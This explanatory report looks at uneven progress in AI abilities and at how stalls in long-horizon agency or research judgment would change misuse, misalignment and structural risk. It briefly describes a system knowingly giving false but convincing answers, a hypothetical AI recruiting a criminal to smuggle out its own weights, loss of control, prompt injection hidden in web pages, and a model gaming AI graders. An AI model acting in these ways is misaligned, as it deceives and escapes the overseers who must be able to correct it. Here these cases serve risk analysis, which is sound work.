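# Uneven stalls in AI abilities and how they change the balance of catastrophic risks

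## Uneven AI progress and the three kinds of risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. One generation of systems can solve competition mathematics problems that most adults cannot, yet fail at tasks a child can do. Researchers call this pattern jaggedness. Developers may eventually close these gaps, or AI may stop improving at some things, such as working for days without supervision or judging which research questions are worth pursuing, while it continues to gain knowledge and get better at programming and persuasion. If that happened, which of the catastrophic risks associated with AI would shrink, which would remain and which would grow?

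An uneven stall in AI progress could change the mix of catastrophic risks as well as their total size, because each kind of risk requires different abilities. A criminal who uses AI for advice can supply the patience and planning himself, so a system that cannot work alone for long may still give him all the help he needs. An AI system acting against its developers has no such partner by default, so it would need to be able to work alone for long. Harms from competition among thousands of firms, or among a few armies, may require only tools good enough to adopt.

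### What jaggedness means

According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit. In the same report, the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was right 50.1% of the time. People score 90.1%, according to United Nations University's summary of the survey. The medal winner and the best clock reader may be different models, and both results predate the systems of autumn 2026, so they illustrate a pattern of uneven progress but don't establish a permanent limit.

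*How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) gives a more everyday example. When Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, they told him to walk.

Such failures are hard to anticipate because people expect AI abilities to go together, as human abilities tend to. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a person's skill at one thing is often a fair guide to their skill at similar things, but an AI's is not. This makes danger harder to judge, since a system's expert answers to chemistry questions are weak evidence that it could run a chemistry project.

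Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, define jaggedness as a departure from the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, whatever the system's overall level of ability. They compare a system with people in aggregate because individuals are uneven too. A system is smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of the human population, or if it outperforms people by the same margin at every task. The paper suggests that jaggedness could either increase or reduce risk. A system with superb coding skills and little awareness of context might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the results. But an uneven system might also lack the breadth to carry out a complex plan alone and still need people to do what it can't, which would make it harder to lose control of. These are hypotheses, and Morris and colleagues call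 for empirical work to test them.

### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

People noticed uneven AI progress before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. He argued that sight and movement evolved over a very long time, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and seems hard only because people are not yet good at it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything and thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers have found worth working on. The disagreement matters for judging a supposed stall, because a gap caused by neglect can close once developers work on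 it.

The word "jagged" entered the subject in September 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. After a baseline test, the researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short lesson in writing prompts. One kind of task was product innovation and marketing work, which called for ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a brand strategy case in which consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

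On the innovation work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced results that human graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which marked the study's journal publication. Consultants in the lower half on the baseline test improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%. On the strategy case, consultants did worse with GPT-4. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the prompting lesson. GPT-4 had processed the numbers correctly but missed the decisive point in the interviews, and its users tended to accept its wrong conclusion.

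Dell'Acqua and colleagues named the boundary between the two kinds of work the jagged technological frontier. Tasks that look equally hard to a professional can lie on opposite sides of it, with no obvious sign of which side a task is on. The evidence of harm comes from a single case and a 2023 model, so the percentages do not describe current systems. The mechanism is more likely to persist. Experienced people doing familiar work lost accuracy because the tool was good at most of the job and gave no warning about the rest, and the prompting lesson did not prevent this.

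Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced the related phrase "jagged intelligence" in a social media post of 25 July 2024. He gave the example of a leading model that had just answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, who had co-written the consultants study, replied within minutes to point out the earlier phrase "jagged frontier", and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the term's origin for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange. Karpathy also contrasted the models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving, as Metz quotes him, "improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood".

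### Stall, lag, slowdown and slow adoption

Jaggedness describes a system at one moment, so even a very jagged system may be improving at everything. An ability has stalled when it has improved little or not at all for longer than the usual gap between model generations. An ability lags when it is behind the others but still improving.

Distinguishing a stall from a lag requires scores from more than one date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the company's own use of coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the software that serves finished models to users. Those two figures don't show whether the weaker results are improving.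 The agents' estimated success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, so long tasks are a lag rather than a stall.

An ability that grows more slowly than forecast can similarly be mistaken for one that has stalled. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents can reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than influential projections implied. He may well be right, but even on his account the agents were still improving.

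In a general slowdown, AI abilities improve more slowly together. This would delay every danger that depends on better AI and leave their relative sizes roughly unchanged. It would show up in measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. Neither figure points to a slowdown, but the higher one does not prove an acceleration, because the two versions of the index differ. The index also cannot rule out a stall in a single ability, because a composite score can keep rising while one of its components stays flat.

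Slow adoption limits how much AI is used without reducing its abilities. A hospital that keeps AI away from its patient records, for example, gains nothing from a system that could summarise them perfectly. This distinction matters for risk because one person can still use AI for an attack even if most organisations are cautious, whereas harms from mass competition can grow only as fast as adoption does. Changes in use can also distort measurements of ability. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of its agents' rising success may come from changes in which tasks its researchers give them.

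### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides the ways AI could severely harm humanity into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. These categories depend on how a harm comes about, and mainly on who, if anyone, intends harm. They don't depend on subject matter, so a cyberattack could belong to more than one category.

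Misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use AI to cause harm. For example, a hacker might use an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure.

Misalignment risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues say such a system causes harm "knowingly", a term they use broadly enough to include an instinctive bias learned in training. Their example is a system giving confident answers that hold up to human scrutiny, even though it has the information to recognise them as false. In the severe form, loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop the system.

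With mistakes, the system causes harm without any such knowledge. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues set this area aside. They argue that, without an adversary, testing and other ordinary safety engineering should work as well as it does against human error, and that few mistakes are grave enough to count as severe harm in their sense. This is reasonable for AI that keeps improving, but less so under an uneven stall, because their first remedy is to make the system more capable, which a stall prevents in the affected ability. Their other remedies are to keep AI out of settings with extreme stakes, check its actions with protective software and deploy it in stages. These all depend on organisations being willing to accept the drawbacks. Mistakes therefore matter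 here mainly as errors that people tolerate under competitive pressure, which makes them close to structural risk.

Structural risk is harm that arises from the way many actors adopt AI and use it to compete, without any of them intending the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the category in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misuses a system or the system that malfunctions. They gave the example of European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and on one prominent account, which historians still debate, that pressure helped to start and widen the war, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody had to misuse them.

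Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence. Suppose better data analysis lets one state track another's missile submarines. The second state can no longer be sure it could retaliate, so in a crisis it faces pressure to strike first, even if its aims are defensive and no AI system takes part in the fighting. They left open how plausible this is.

Competition can also make AI systems less safe. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off that braking because they feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside its rivals.

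Shah and colleagues call a harm structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it. The Uber crash is a mixed case by that test, because one engineer who left the automatic braking on might have saved a life, but the pressure to switch it off would have remained. Shah and colleagues do not claim that their risk areas are separate or complete, and mixed cases are common. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

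### Two supposed stalls

Long-horizon agency is the ability to carry out a task of many dependent steps over hours, days or longer without human correction. If it stopped improving while other abilities kept improving, new systems would know more, write better code and argue more persuasively than old ones, but any long project would still need a person to catch accumulating errors, restart the work and decide what comes next.

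Research judgment is the ability to choose which questions, ideas and results are worth pursuing when no quick test can settle the matter. If research judgment stopped improving while agency continued to improve, a system might run experiments unattended for a week and still depend on people to decide which ones were worth running. Either ability can improve without the other, much as a scientist with excellent judgment may be hopeless at managing a laboratory. The two also affect different risks, because agency determines how far an AI system can act in the world by itself, while research judgment determines how far AI can take over the work of improving AI.

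Shah and colleagues considered a more even system, one that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Under either stall, AI could pass that level in some abilities and never reach it in others, so a plan designed for the more even system might guard against the wrong risks.

Both stalls are hypothetical. According to Infobae, OpenAI's staff complain that their agents lack "research taste", but some of them credit Codex, the company's coding agent, with contributing to ideas behind its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system could learn to overcome its own weaknesses.

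## Why some abilities could stop improving while others continue

Whether uneven progress could turn into a stall depends on its cause. If an ability lags because developers have neglected it, they can start working on it. An obstacle that is harder to remove, such as having no way to tell a good result from a bad one, could hold an ability back for much longer.

### Helen Toner's four causes

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner suggests four reasons why AI may stay uneven. One is that some results are much easier to check than others. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and code because they can score its answers. They can't do that for business strategy, which may take years to succeed or fail, and they can't easily do it for planning a child's summer, which means fitting together camps, dates, friends and reviews. Planning a summer doesn't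 take great intellect, but it is hard to say what a correct plan would be.

Toner's next cause is the difficulty of giving a model the context it needs. A model works from the text in its context window, the material it can take in at one time. A programmer can paste a codebase straight into it. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages finances at CSET, their policy research centre at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward university systems, know which guidance is out of date and know whom to ask for an exception. Much of this knowledge isn't written down, and Toner expects that a system built to handle it at Georgetown would have to be rebuilt for another employer. A person who knows the workplace can supply some of the missing context, so this obstacle limits AI working alone more than AI working as an assistant.

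In some settings, people also try to make AI systems fail. An agent that reads the open web may encounter a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a page for the agent to follow. Military users face opponents with even stronger reasons to do this. A scientist who uses AI to analyse data usually has no such opponents.

The last cause is physical work. Robots can already do some materials research by mixing a compound and measuring its properties. But Toner's husband, a chemist, does research that involves building a part, finding out why it doesn't quite work and building another. Toner doubts that an AI without decades of hands-on experience could advise him as well as a veteran colleague could, even over a video call.

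Toner thinks AI is probably improving at many of these things, so on her account they explain why some abilities lag. A lag would become a stall only if the obstacle set a fixed limit or grew as fast as the models improved. In adversarial work the obstacle might grow that fast, because attackers get better tools too. Physical work seems less relevant to the supposed stall in research judgment, at least within AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

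### Memory and learning on the job

Toner's colleague presumably learned the university's systems by using them. Most language models can't learn this way, because ordinary use doesn't change their weights. A model retains what it discovers during a job only while the information remains in its context window, unless the surrounding software saves it as notes and supplies them again later. After six months, an employee has a feel for the work that she might struggle to put into words, and that even an agent's long file of notes might therefore miss.

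This could hold back long-horizon agency while knowledge kept growing. Each new model might know more at the start of a job but still learn very little during it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system probably needs some minimum of memory or planning skill to have much effect on society, even if it excels at mathematics. The argument is plausible given how the systems work, but it doesn't establish how many failures on long tasks come from poor memory.

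### Learning from results that a computer can check

Developers first train a language model to imitate examples, and it tends to do best where examples are plentiful. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this with a small model and the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. After training on solutions to a million randomly scrambled boards, the model solved 99.9% of new random boards. But it failed on a board one move from completion, and it assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of its solution, so its training data included almost no easy boards. Large models may fail for other reasons, but the experiment shows that a model can master hard cases and still fail easy ones.

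Reinforcement learning lets a model go beyond imitation by practising. It works especially well on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program scores each attempt, for example by running the code against tests or comparing the final answer with the known one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Developers repeat this with many problems. Because the score depends on the result and not on resemblance to a human solution, the model can find methods that were not in its training examples.

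AI systems get far less practice at choosing research directions than at tasks that can be tested quickly. If a test takes one second, a single machine can score a million attempts in under twelve days, whereas a team that tries one research direction at a time, at six months each, gets two results a year. Those results are also hard to interpret, because a good idea may fail through poor execution, and nobody finds out how the rejected ideas would have fared. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives the same basic explanation for why models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. Long tasks have a milder version of the problem. When an agent takes a thousand steps and the only feedback is that it failed, the training algorithm has little information about which step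 was wrong.

Morris and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable rewards may make models more jagged and that more or different data in the first stage of training may make them smoother, and they present both as possibilities for developers to investigate. Naam adds that the need for automatic scoring also biases benchmarks towards neat tasks and away from messy work. The abilities hardest to train are therefore often the hardest to measure.

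Persuasion within a single conversation could keep improving even if research judgment did not, because people can provide quick feedback on it. No program can prove that an argument is convincing, but a developer could ask people how strongly they hold a view before and after they talk to a model, and reward the model for the change. A charity could count donations. These signals are noisier than automated checks of code or mathematics, but they arrive within minutes or days, and a second model could learn to predict them and then score practice conversations in bulk.

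Persuasion that depends on months of trust has much slower feedback. Toner similarly thought in 2025 that AI was already very good at building relationships with individuals by text, but would take longer to match an experienced executive at managing a group of people with competing interests. A model might also learn to score well without persuading anyone. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He was describing his general impression of the model, not its persuasion, but the same problem could arise in training a model to persuade.

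### How small errors limit long tasks

AI agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Long sequences are difficult because small chances of error add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent and any mistake ruins the task. It will complete about 90% of 10-step tasks, 50% of 69-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

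If the error rate fell from 1% to 0.1% per step, the agent would have an even chance of completing a 693-step task. Small improvements in reliability can therefore greatly extend the tasks an agent can complete. But if the error rate stopped falling, the length of those tasks would stop growing, however much the agent knew. This is perhaps the simplest way long-horizon agency could stall while other abilities keep improving.

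METR measures progress on long tasks with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of METR's data. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

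2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is its 50% time horizon. The formula is the same as for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.32 times T50, and the 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of T50.

The formula worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates on 21 February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes, more than four times METR's estimate.

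Some of this gap could be measurement error. METR had few very long tasks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12 hours for the same model's 50% horizon. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. But with a constant failure rate, even a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 42 minutes. The 80% estimate has its own error, so this one pair of estimates isn't conclusive, but it fits a constant failure rate poorly.

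Ord had already changed his mind by then. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and found that it fell for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026. The curve's shape parameter equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls. It was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would be more likely to succeed at very long tasks. The agents' figure had barely changed over the years, and their horizons had grown because they failed less often throughout a task. Even this curve doesn't fit Opus 4.6 well, since a shape of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of a little over two hours, about double METR's estimate.

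A misfit with Ord's formula doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but is higher for some kinds of task than for others. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all of the difficult kind, and its remaining successes come from the easier kind. Its overall success rate then falls more and more slowly, even though the agent doesn't become more reliable during any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that, for the type of curve METR fits, this explanation is always possible when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 7% of the 50% horizon.

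Zhao shows that repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. On METR's original task set, the results for five leading models suggest that the failure rate rises over at least part of a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded. This finding depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and on METR's newer task set the result varies with how METR obtained its human times.

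The difference matters for predicting a stall. A failure rate that rises during a task would suggest that agents lose track of their work, which better memory might fix. A falling rate would suggest that early misunderstandings cause most failures. If the rate varies between tasks, agents have gaps in particular skills, which developers might fill one at a time. The uncertainty is greatest for work that demands very high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data don't show which curve is right.

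### The case that weak abilities will catch up

People who expect jaggedness to fade can accept everything above and still argue that the obstacles are temporary. Skills may transfer. A model that learns from programming to divide up a problem, test its guesses and go back after a mistake could do the same when it plans an event or designs an experiment. Weak abilities have also improved fast before. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, Morris and colleagues give scores of 41% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The human average was 64.2%, so the score went from well below average to somewhat above it in one model generation. The scores don't show whether the improvement came from transfer or from training aimed at that kind of puzzle.

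According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review sees the central question as how far abilities transfer from verifiable tasks to work that is harder to score. The transfer looks incomplete so far. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

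Tools can make up for a model's remaining weaknesses. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that calculators, search engines and code generators could change a model's profile substantially. Software can also save an agent's notes and check its work. If a checker caught and repaired nine errors in ten, an agent with 99% reliability per step would reach 99.9%, and its success on hundred-step tasks would rise from 37% to about 90%. An agent can also retry a task when a program can recognise a correct final result. Three independent attempts at a task with a 37% success rate would produce at least one success about 75% of the time. Retrying is also getting cheaper. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year.

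Repeated attempts are less useful than this arithmetic implies, because they tend to fail together. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which every run had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Repeated attempts also help less without a reliable way to recognise success, because a checker may approve the wrong answer.

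The strongest argument against a lasting stall is that AI could fix its own weaknesses by speeding up AI research. It could start doing this without good research judgment. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found engineering takes up much of the effort in machine-learning research, so a model that programs well could speed up the field while people still chose the questions. Faster research might then produce better memory, better training methods and eventually better judgment. Genewein and colleagues add that AI may already be improving the training data for its successors, and that models could learn from their own interactions with simulations and the real world if good human-written data ran out.

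Some evidence supports such a loop. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and attributed most of a recent acceleration there to the use of AI. METR also saw no sign of major obstacles over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz goes much further, writing that there are no clear bottlenecks and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

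However, METR's estimate relies on an index of easily checked tasks, so it is weak evidence about whether the loop would improve abilities that are hard to check. Automated researchers can run a thousand experiments on a new memory system and keep the version with the best score. To improve research judgment in the same way, they would first need a score for it. They might find one, perhaps by training models to predict which past projects succeeded, but more computing power and faster programming don't guarantee this. A lasting stall is therefore more plausible for research judgment than for long-horizon agency, because developers can check the results of many long tasks.

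Toner and the Google DeepMind researchers all allow that progress could become more even. Toner says that those who expect automated research to remove AI's weaknesses "might be right", and that uneven progress is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things. Morris and colleagues also accept that jaggedness may be temporary. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, concede that progress under current methods might reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. An OpenAI specialist quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* claims to be better than the company's agents at spotting which ideas deserve attention, but is not at all certain that this will remain true for long.

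## Measuring an uneven ability profile and defining a stall

To tell whether an ability has stalled, an evaluator has to choose which abilities to compare, put their scores on a common scale and track each one over time. A poor choice at any step can make progress look like a stall or hide a real one.

### Choosing the abilities

An ability profile lists a system's measured level in each of several abilities. Morris and colleagues describe choosing these abilities from the mental faculties that psychologists study in people, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the tasks people use AI for.

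*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. It builds a cognitive profile from ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of statistical analysis of human ability tests. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

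That total more than doubled, but the scores for some abilities didn't change. Mathematics rose from 4 points to 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, while long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, stayed at 0. Retrieval of stored knowledge stayed at 4 and speed at 3. Scores from two dates on such a coarse scale are not enough to establish three stalls, since a system could improve a little at memory storage and still score 0.

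Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile along with the total, which can hide such gaps. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system with 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage would still get nine points for its speed, and Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. An evaluator looking for a stall can avoid this dispute by keeping the scores separate.

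*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure, also with ten faculties. Evaluators would keep the test questions private so that developers couldn't train on them, and an independent party would audit the tests and results. Evaluators would also give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The profile would show what percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty. Many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking.

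Cognitive profiles are compact and can help explain why a system fails. But Morris and colleagues warn that human categories may lead evaluators to overlook abilities that people lack, and that good results on cognitive tests may not carry over to real work. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) tries to connect cognitive profiles to real work. Its estimates differ in level across AI systems, but the profiles have broadly the same shape, with language among the strongest abilities and action planning among the weakest. A weakness that many systems share is more likely to come from common training methods than from one developer's neglect.

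Practical skills are easier for a user or policymaker to interpret than broad faculties, and many benchmarks already measure them, but it is hard to decide how many to include. Morris and colleagues note that O\*NET, an American occupational database, lists 232 work activities and that its European counterpart, ESCO, lists about 14,000 skills, so any short list is somewhat arbitrary. A short list can still show differences that broad faculties would hide. For example, OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but succeeded at only 35% of tasks that involved launching them.

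A profile based on actual use shows where AI is already affecting the economy, but it reveals changes late because people have to adopt a system before its effects appear. The economic value of a task also varies with time and place.

Practical skills are the best starting point for measuring the two stalls considered here, because neither cognitive framework lists long-horizon agency or research judgment among its ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues treat planning as part of on-the-spot reasoning, and Burnell and colleagues place it under executive functions. But an agent that works for days has to plan, remember and notice its own mistakes, and it could do well on separate tests of these abilities and still fail at the job. Burnell and colleagues also say that cognitive tests can't replace tests of whole tasks. A cognitive profile is useful later, for working out why progress has stopped.

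The evaluator must also decide whether to test a model alone or with its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a strength compensates for a weakness, as when a very long context window substitutes for long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, which seems right for judging risk, since an attacker or a company would use the tools too. The score then depends partly on the software around the model, so an evaluator should record changes to that software separately from changes to the model.

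### The jaggedness index

A mark in a mathematics exam and a percentage of puzzles solved are on different scales. Morris and colleagues convert both into distances from human performance. For each task they take the system's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores vary:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 is one standard deviation above the human average, which is better than about 84% of people if human scores follow a normal distribution. Morris and colleagues then clip the z-scores at a limit. If the limit is 3, for example, a score of 8 counts as 3 and a score of −8 counts as −3. Without a limit, one score far above the human range could outweigh all the others.

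The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄ is the average of those scores. J is zero when a system is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models. The mathematics test is the 2025 AIME, an American competition exam with 15 questions, and the visual reasoning test is ARC-AGI-1.

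| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. The gap was about 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks but had improved more at the weaker one, so its profile was smoother.

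The example only illustrates the method, and its numbers depend heavily on the choice of tests and comparison groups. Morris and colleagues compare the models' mathematics scores with those of experts, but their visual reasoning scores with those of the general population. If they had used ordinary adults for both, the mathematics z-scores would probably be higher and the models would look more jagged. The tests also have different ceilings, so even a model that answered every question correctly would count as somewhat jagged. Its z-scores would be 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning, which gives a J of 0.47.

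### Why the index cannot identify a stall

J measures the spread between abilities at one time, so you can't tell from a change in J which abilities have improved. Suppose a system has z-scores of 1 in coding and 0 in planning, and its successor has 2 and 0.5. Both abilities improved, so planning hasn't stalled, but J rises from 0.50 to 0.75 because planning fell further behind coding.

The index can also fall during a stall. If coding stays at 2 while planning rises from 0 to 1, J drops from 1.0 to 0.5 because planning is catching up, even though coding has stopped improving.

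Clipping also makes an ability that improves from 3 to 5 standard deviations above the human average appear unchanged. Percentiles have the same limitation once a system outperforms everyone in the human sample. To detect a stall, an evaluator needs a separate record for each ability, preferably on a scale with no fixed top. The time horizon has no fixed top in principle, since someone can always devise a longer task.

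### A working test

This report proposes the following test for a stall, which is not an established standard. Before seeing new results, the evaluator chooses a measure of the ability and an earlier period from which to calculate its trend. The evaluator then projects that trend forward and checks whether the whole uncertainty interval around the new result falls below the projection.

Suppose the best available agent has a time horizon of 10 hours, and horizons have been doubling every four months. At that rate, the horizon would double three times in a year and reach 80 hours. Instead, the best agent at the end of that year has a measured horizon of 14 hours, with an interval of 7 to 28 hours. Even 28 hours is far below 80, so this counts as a sharp slowdown.

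It doesn't yet count as a stall, because the interval includes both 10 hours, which would mean no growth, and 28 hours, which would mean a doubling about every eight months. Suppose that after another year the best agent measures 15 hours, with an interval of 7.5 to 30. The old trend would have produced six doublings over the two years. Even 30 hours would mean only about 1.6, roughly a quarter of the old pace, and the central estimate has hardly changed since the previous year. That second flat period would count as a stall. If the new measurement had been 28 hours instead, the horizon would have doubled in a year, and the ability would be lagging.

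Waiting for a second period guards against announcing a stall too early. According to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, many articles declared in late 2024 that AI progress had stalled, after OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that just enlarging models no longer brought proportional gains. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set records on several of the hardest benchmarks, often by ten percentage points or more. Waiting would also delay confirmation of a real stall by a year.

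The result also depends on which earlier period is used to estimate the trend. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period since GPT-2. At that pace, a 10-hour horizon would reach about 36 hours in a year, and an interval ending at 28 hours would fall only slightly short of the projection. Uncertainty about the trend or the 10-hour starting figure could then explain the difference.

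METR's comparison at Anthropic has the same weakness. Infobae reports that progress on the company's own benchmark index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Similarly, a return to normal after an unusually fast period could look like a slowdown.

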